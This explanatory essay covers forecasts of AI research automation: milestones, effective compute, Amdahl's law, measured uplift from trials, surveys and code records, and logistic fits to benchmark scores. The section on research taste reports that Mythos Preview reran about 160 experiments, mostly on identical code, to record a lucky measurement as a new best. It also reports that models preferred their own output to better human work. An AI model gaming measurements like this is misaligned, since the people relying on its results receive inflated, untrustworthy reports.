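# Forecasting the automation of AI research: its pace, its disruptions and its limits

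## What these forecasts predict

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems: devising changes to a model or its training, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems already do part of this work. Forecasters try to estimate when AI will do all of it, how much faster AI will then improve, and where the acceleration will stop. They are most interested in a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI sooner. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against the loop.

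The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The group has since replaced the calculations behind the story with a more careful model. Forethought, a research organisation, has studied how far AI could improve its own software. Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, and METR measures what AI systems can do.

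### One turn of the research cycle

A researcher starts with an idea, say a new way to filter training data. Someone has to turn it into code, try it on a small model, watch for bugs, and decide from the result whether to drop it or test it at a larger scale. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between for testing and debugging. Ideas that work at one scale move up to the next, and the best end up in the big run.

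Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI research into experiment implementation (coding, running, monitoring) and experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, working out what a result implies). Skill at selection is called research taste. They expected AI to take over implementation sooner, because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easy to check, whereas there are no reference answers for whether an experiment was worth running.

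Events have followed that order so far. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's new code (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*). Yet by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" only 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The gap may be closing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with verifiable answers.

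### Software progress and effective compute

AI companies can improve their models by using more computing power, or compute, or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods that get more capability from the same compute. The second route is called software progress. Forecasts of AI research automation deal mostly with software because improvements there feed back into research sooner. A company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

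Forecasters combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company doubles the compute in its training runs and also finds methods that reach the same ability with a fifth of the compute, its effective compute grows tenfold.

The rate of software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years later and trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. A statistical analysis in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a factor of about six. The first article's best guess is ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it cites published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300.

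The formula also treats software efficiency as one number that holds for training runs of every size, but some improvements help more in larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was more efficient than an older design called the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 in experiments with 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training compute, and by a factor of 26 with thirty times as much. Part of the past gains in efficiency may therefore come from using a few old ideas at larger scale, rather than from new ideas. If so, AI researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips would gain less than the historical rate suggests. Better data may explain much of the rest of the past gains.

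### The milestones

Forecasters predict when AI will reach a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project has changed how it defines some of these milestones since 2025, so dates from different years do not always refer to the same thing.

An AI is an automated coder if the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a present-day company receives the AI, gives it 5% of the company's compute and removes every human programmer. The AI qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with the human programmers and no AI. People could still be useful for coding after that point, but the company could do without them.

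AI 2027 used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when, with the same 5% of compute, it can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. Comparing AI 2027's date for a superhuman coder with a later date for an automated coder therefore understates how far the forecasters have pushed back their predictions, because the newer date is for an easier milestone.

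A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the parts that need research taste. AI 2027 again required it to work 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers. The newer model drops both figures and requires only that the AI could replace a staff of researchers who were all as good as the company's best.

The next stage is general ability. The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, such a system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

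Superintelligence is a more distant milestone. To reach it, an AI's lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group has a parallel milestone for AI research, the superintelligent AI researcher, and measures the gap there in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median one, the AI must be nine above the median.

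The takeoff is the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence, and it lasts under a year in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project says its model translates research ability into general ability very roughly, so its dates for the last two milestones are less reliable than its dates for coding.

### Three kinds of speed-up

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated it at 2. Anthropic employees' answers in an internal survey in April averaged 4, but Kokotajlo suspects that the employees overestimated it.

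Research labour includes reading, planning, arguing and puzzling over results, as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the speed-up of all this labour at a factor of 1.7 in a private estimate that the AI Futures Project quotes. The group presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

The progress multiplier is N if one week of software research with AI achieves as much as N weeks without any AI newer than 2024. It can be far smaller than the gain in labour, because experiments still have to run on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but software progress about five times faster.

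Even this number overstates the speedup in overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute, which faster software research does not accelerate. If the split is exactly even, a progress multiplier of 5 makes overall progress (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 times as fast.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the multiplier compares research with and without AI from the same starting point. A multiplier of 2 therefore doesn't mean that software will keep improving at twice its old rate indefinitely. An AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold would achieve very little if software were already close to its limits. In the timelines model published with AI 2027, a doubled research speed wrongly doubled the rate of improvement indefinitely. Correcting this error, and lowering the estimates of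 how much AI helps before it reaches the superhuman coder level, moved the forecast for reaching that level about two years later.

Headlines often report another quantity, the overall pace of a company's progress, whatever the cause. For example, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

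### Amdahl's law

Coding a hundred times faster might yield only five times the progress, largely because of Amdahl's law, an old rule from computer design. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, a job that used to take one day now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* days. The speed-up is one divided by that number. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *f*).

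| Fraction of the work affected (*f*) | Speed-up if that part becomes nearly instant | Speed-up if that part becomes 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 23 |

A company that automates half its research work at best doubles its speed, and going from 90% to 99% automation adds far more speed than all the automation before it. The same reasoning applies to claims about code output. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In a discussion of this attempt, a commenter considered the case where half of working time goes on things other than code. If that other work is a strict bottleneck and nobody writes code that goes to waste, output can at most double, however fast the coding gets. A company that reports a much larger rise is either writing a lot of less valuable code or facing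 a looser bottleneck.

Some critics of AI 2027 use Amdahl's law to argue that the speed-up has a ceiling. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes the list of tasks stays the same. An AI that cannot write code at all but picks experiments that are each three times as informative would triple progress, even though coding would still take half of everyone's time. The reply is logically sound, and it shifts the dispute to how far research taste can rise above the human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe it can rise enormously, but their evidence is slight: salaries, conversations, and a survey of eight friends who work or worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For coding alone, Lifland accepts something like a ceiling. In the AXRP interview, he recalled that unlimited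 coding labour, with compute and research taste held fixed, gives a speed-up of around 15 times in the newer model.

### Scenario, model and recommendation

AI 2027 is a single detailed scenario. Its writers tried to get the main points right, such as the rough date and the shape of the acceleration, and filled in the rest with specifics they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. A writer also can't just choose the most likely event at every step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, that method always leaves it out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. A reader who checks such a scenario line by line will find many misses, most of which have little bearing on whether the forecast was good.

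A model's forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the severity of compute shortages. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted its output by judgement to give a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The distribution also depends on choices that the data do not settle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing one parameter, for whether AI's progress to longer tasks accelerates, could shift the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

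*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, uses a scenario to present the course the group recommends. Its dates describe what could happen if governments and companies took that advice, and should not count as the group's prediction.

### What bounds the forecasts

Work that AI cannot yet do sets the nearest limit, as Amdahl's law describes. A more distant limit is the efficiency of software, since any given ability must require some minimum of compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the point at which AI fully automates AI research. Forethought takes recent growth in effective compute to be about tenfold a year, so reaching the limit would take 6 to 16 years at that rate, and much less time if research accelerates. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, assumes much less room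 for improvement. By default, it caps total software progress at 10,000 times the early 2025 level, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low.

Events and policy can stop the process well before software improvements run out. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for slowdowns. Some of its forecasters already assumed there would be none, but its supplementary material implied an allowance for them. If a government restricted training runs or a war cut off the supply of chips, the dates would be too early, but this would not show that the model was wrong about the technology.

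The tests that supply the data have limits too. Most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months of release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). METR's time horizon tests, which anchored the original AI Futures Model, have almost reached that point. They rate an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Other measures have no maximum score but capture only part of what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed setting shared limits on development using pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could make its models much better at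 AI research there without changing the loss.

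## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research now

Every forecast of AI research automation starts from an estimate of how much AI helps today. Researchers rely on indirect evidence for this, because no company has an identical counterpart working without AI. They time programmers with and without AI, ask staff how much it helps them, and infer the gain from the code a company produces. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving, because they study different people and different generations of AI, and measure different quantities.

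### Controlled trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

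In August 2025 METR started a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. These reductions correspond to working at about 1.2 and 1.04 times normal speed, the range that Kokotajlo cites. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new recruits.

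METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken.

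TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains in the same data. The overall speed-up was 6%. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. So there were no enormous gains among the tasks in the trial, but the data don't cover the tasks that developers kept out. The result is best treated as a rough lower bound on the speed-up in open-source programming with the tools of late 2025.

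### Staff surveys

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher numbers.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Median 1.25 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff from research teams | Median about 4 |

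Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release, gave a geometric mean of about 4, apparently from the March poll. The geometric mean limits the influence of a few very high answers. The AI Futures Project uses the rise from 1.25 to 4 to estimate how fast uplift is growing, although the two figures come from different samples and use different kinds of average. Heavy users of a tool probably gain more from it than their colleagues do. If so, a broader sample in September would have given an even lower figure, and the real rise was steeper than the table shows.

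The middle row should be read with more caution, since a single answer of 8 raises the mean of the 16 answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic nevertheless relied on a survey of 16 staff as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research jobs. Anthropic's older tests were no longer useful because the models passed nearly all of them.

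In the March poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, respondents were asked to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than they reported, because many of them may not have thought hard about the question's wording.

Claims about how much AI raises productivity can mean very different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings of "four times more productive". One is that a company's AI is as valuable to it as having staff who do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is a weaker claim, because staff with AI take on jobs that they would never have done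 by hand. A third is that AI is equivalent to quadrupling the number of employees, which helps less than making the existing ones four times faster. Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain in the speed of all work very unlikely for Mythos Preview. Its own low-confidence guess was 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

METR (2026) asked a wider range of engineers and researchers how much AI increased the value of their work, rather than its speed. The median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the measure. Asked the same question about each year, respondents put the gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for the same proportional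 error would reduce Anthropic's figure of 4 to 2.8, though people with another year of practice may judge their gains better.

### Records of finished work

Records of finished work don't depend on people's memories. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to which AI companies' own engineers contribute. It collected 7,524 accepted changes from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI, and Epoch AI took the median. It then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

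Totals above 24 hours, more than anyone could do by hand in a day, occurred on 2% of days in the second quarter of 2025, about 1% in the rest of that year, 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. The share of days above 12 hours reached 25%. The work done on the other three-quarters was still within reach of an engineer without AI, so the study is better evidence of a growing number of exceptional days than of a large average speed-up. The estimates also varied between AI judges. For the median change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

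Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), whose method Epoch AI adapted, has the same problem. It used an AI judge to review 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, but METR believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower. Kwa gives the example of METR staff sometimes using AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have spent days doing that by hand, so AI did not save those days.

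Kwa's own estimate begins with the quantity of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The simplest version of Kwa's model is

researcher speed-up = *M*<sup>β</sup>

where *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers are 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing except code.

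The formula assumes that coding can partly replace other research work and that researchers still spend half their time on it. Kwa tested two alternatives. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would move most of their time away from coding. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the overall speed-up would be 2.75. If code easily replaces other work, researchers would spend almost all their time coding, a 4.2-fold gain per hour would explain the same output, and the overall speed-up would be 3.07. The estimate barely changes because a very large gain in coding speed is consistent with the observed output only if the extra code is worth little.

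The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up the most important code less than the rest, the researcher speed-up falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Other METR researchers disagree with the assumptions. The model also relies on people dividing their time rationally, but some may write more code simply because it has become fun.

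### What companies report about their own pace

An AI company can also check whether its models are improving faster than before. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share of new code that AI generates across Google had grown from 25% in October 2024 to 75%.

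In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Both statements can be true because they make different comparisons. The October index compares recent progress with past progress, whereas a claim about what caused the gains compares them with what would have happened without AI. If good ideas have become harder to find, human researchers alone might now improve models at two-thirds of their old pace, and AI that made them 1.5 times faster would only return progress to its old level. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The statements would conflict if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had already pushed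 progress well above its earlier rate. The October account is stronger evidence on that question because it rests on measurements rather than an executive's judgement in an interview.

Anthropic found an acceleration in an index, adapted from Epoch AI's, that combines scores from many benchmarks. In April 2026 the index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and that sometimes the model had only carried out a human's plan reliably. Anthropic put the progress multiplier below 2.

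In June, the next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence of a single jump rather than a self-reinforcing acceleration. It still judged that AI's effect fell "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the model's contribution to research speed as in line with current trends. In November, METR gave a considerably higher estimate, attributing most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI.

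Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic keeps the research advances and most of its internal measures secret. Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold for additional concern. Anthropic also argued that, even if AI had caused the April acceleration, the cause would be older models rather than Mythos Preview. Redwood Research objects that if weaker models had sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up more.

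### Research taste

Most of the evidence so far concerns coding. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI also chooses good experiments.

Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed its models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the human's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement between models, but because Anthropic picked the 129 moments for the human's poor choices, it does not show that Mythos Preview generally chooses next steps better than Anthropic's researchers do.

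Mythos Preview showed poor research taste during ordinary work. After it finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights of an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it judged the quality of its own ideas badly and drew overconfident conclusions.

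In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six newer models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

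P-Zero Research's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, seem hard to reconcile with this, but its tasks have verifiable answers, and AI does especially well on work it can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in early 2026 that, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI could handle tasks about 20 times longer than it could on METR's usual ones. It also estimated that taste was improving much more slowly than general skill as an agent, and that matching top human researchers was at least several years away. P-Zero Research's evaluation is evidence that it will happen sooner. The evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast research taste improves, but only from 2.1 to 2.3 on the AI Futures Model's scale. Kokotajlo kept his at 3.

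Epoch AI's tasks are closer to deciding what to investigate, so its results are the better guide to current research taste. But Epoch AI studies AI rather than training it, and a company with fast, automatic tests for its experiments may get more out of the same models.

### From a coding uplift to a progress multiplier

Suppose AI makes coding four times faster but helps with nothing else, at a company where researchers used to spend half their time on code. By Kwa's formula, research labour becomes 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 2 times as productive. Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution between coding and other work, would give 1.6 times.

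The researchers still need compute for their experiments. Redwood Research's rough formula for this is

progress multiplier = (labour speed-up)<sup>0.55</sup> × (increase in experiment compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Holding compute constant isolates the effect of AI and makes the second factor 1, so the progress multiplier is 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.5. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. A fourfold gain in coding therefore makes the overall pace (2/3 × 1.5) + 1/3, or about 1.3 times what it would be without AI.

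If the fourfold gain applied to every part of the researchers' work, Redwood Research's formula would give a much larger result, with a progress multiplier of about 2.15 and an overall pace of 1.75. Redwood said it would therefore expect an automated coder far sooner if it believed this interpretation of Anthropic's survey.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which in the example would put the progress multiplier between 1.2 and 1.6. Anthropic appears to assume an even lower value. It wrote that its overall pace would double only with an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what its staff reported. If that number refers to all research labour, it implies an exponent of around 0.25. Redwood Research thinks a labour speed-up of about 5 would be enough to double the pace, and estimates that the figure under the AI Futures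 Model would be about 8. This disagreement affects the forecast more than whether the survey result should have been 3 or 4.

### Choosing a starting value

A starting value has to refer to a particular quantity, company and date. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 2x speedup is reasonable for coding at the leading companies in August 2026, with a range from about 1.2x to 4x. Kokotajlo reached it by weighing METR's trial, Anthropic's survey and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7x for all research labour, so averaging it with those sources would count the same evidence twice.

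A forecast of research speed needs the progress multiplier instead. Redwood Research's formula converts Greenblatt's 1.7 into a multiplier of 1.3, and Kwa's 2.5 into about 1.7. A coding uplift of 2, with no help elsewhere and the low exponent of 0.3, gives only 1.1. At the high end, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. If that estimate measures all progress, AI alone raised the overall pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. This corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.2 if software accounts for two-thirds of progress. But the estimate covers only well-defined tasks, where AI companies can most easily improve their models, so 2.2 is probably too high for research in general.

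A progress multiplier of about 1.5, with a range from 1.1 to 2.2, is therefore a sensible starting value for the leading company at the end of 2026. This is slightly higher than Greenblatt's figure implies because models have improved since August. Google DeepMind's steady index is a reason to keep the low end of the range, especially for other companies.

The choice also affects how a forecaster should interpret past trends. The AI Futures Project used to assume that AI was not yet speeding up progress noticeably, and corrected this in August because the error made its forecast dates too early. If AI already makes software research 1.5 times as fast, the recent rate of software progress includes that speedup. A future AI with a progress multiplier of 5 would make software research only 3.3 times as fast as it is today, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

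## Forecasting a benchmark score that has a maximum

Many forecasters project AI's abilities by extending the trend in its scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that an AI gets right, so the score cannot exceed 100%.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, show why a straight-line forecast fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those two results rises about 14 points a year and reaches 100% in 2024. But GPT-4o scored only 88.7% that year, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

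### The logistic curve

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape because the tasks vary in difficulty. A weak AI fails nearly all of them. As it improves, more and more tasks come within its reach, until only the hardest are left and further improvement adds little to the score. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

*s*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)))

Here *s*(*t*) is the score at time *t*, and *c* is the ceiling that the score approaches. The midpoint *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date when the score is half of *c*. The steepness *k* sets how fast the score climbs. If *k* is 0.25 per month, a score far below the ceiling grows by about 28% a month.

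Dividing the score by its distance from the ceiling and taking the logarithm gives

ln(*s* / (*c* − *s*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

The left side is the logit of the score, which rises in a straight line with slope *k*. A forecaster can therefore convert the scores to logits, extend the line and convert back. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. A score of exactly 0 or *c* has no finite logit, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, moves such scores slightly inside those limits before converting them.

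The slope depends on the benchmark as well as on the pace of AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the logit of a score as the gap between an AI's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a number that is larger when the tasks are similar in difficulty. If ability grows steadily, the slope *k* is that number times the rate of growth. Scores on a benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty can therefore rise quickly while AI improves at its usual pace. If automating AI research makes ability grow faster, the line bends upwards, so a fit to old scores gives dates that are too late.

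### Ceilings below 100%

The true ceiling can be lower than 100%, the value forecasters often choose for *c*. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Some tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, and others are so ambiguous that two good answers differ. When people grade the work, they may disagree about whether it passes.

About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score near 93%. A logistic curve through the 2020 and 2023 scores gives 96% for 2025 with a ceiling of 100%, and 92% with a ceiling of 93%. The lower forecast is much closer to GPT-4.1's score of 90.2%.

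Checking the tasks by hand does not remove every error. Human annotators screened the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. The models that Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Claude Fable 5, as listed by Tech Jack Solutions, which is above the ceiling of around 90% that a forecaster might reasonably have set from the earlier figures. Either fewer than 10% of the problems are faulty, or the model passed some faulty ones, which can happen if it saw the accepted solutions in training. An error rate is therefore good evidence about the ceiling but not a strict limit on scores.

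Google researchers found many more flaws while building a benchmark of short, easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested families of closely related questions on people, which left 251 families. Their audit then removed 115 of these (46%) for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. One bad question could remove a family of five, so 46% is not the error rate for single questions. The researchers had also kept only questions that some model got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter.

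Some benchmarks have no agreed maximum. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, scored so that 0 is the level of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) took the maximum to be 1.67. Epoch AI calculated 1.82, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) put it at around 2.0. The best result in 2025, a score of 1.13, is therefore 68%, 62% or 57% of the maximum, depending on the estimate.

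### Two curves for the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%.

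The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve to these two scores, which are 13 months apart, first with a ceiling of 100% and then with a ceiling of 80%.

| | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, October 2025 | −3.66 | −3.43 |
| Logit, November 2026 | −0.35 | 0.07 |
| Slope *k* per month | 0.255 | 0.269 |
| Score in February 2027 | 60% | 56% |
| Score in May 2027 | 76% | 67% |
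| Score in September 2027 | 90% | 75% |

The logit of 90% is 2.20, so the curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% in another (2.20 + 0.35) / 0.255 = 10 months, while the curve with a ceiling of 80% never reaches it. Both curves pass through the two known scores, and their slopes differ by only 6%. Well below the ceiling, both are close to the same exponential, so a forecaster can learn a good deal about the slope from early scores but very little about the ceiling.

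Even the slope is less certain than it appears in the table. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, in an update that the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026. Both curves put the July score at 20% or 21%, so progress was slower than the fitted slope before July and faster afterwards. With a ceiling of 100%, the slope before July would bring the index to 90% in just under a year, and the slope after July would do so in about eight months. The first score is also based on only about six successful projects, and three more or fewer would move the date by a similar amount.

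The test conditions changed as well. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a limit of $30 per project for the original agents. By July, the Center for AI Safety was allowing $150 for Fable 5 and had added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Some of the rise must come from these changes. Changing the graders would matter even more. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%.

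Nobody has measured the index's ceiling. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but the evaluators were mostly judging failures, and two evaluators who rejected everything would always agree. To estimate the ceiling, one would need to know how often evaluators reject work by a second competent professional.

### How well fitted curves have predicted scores

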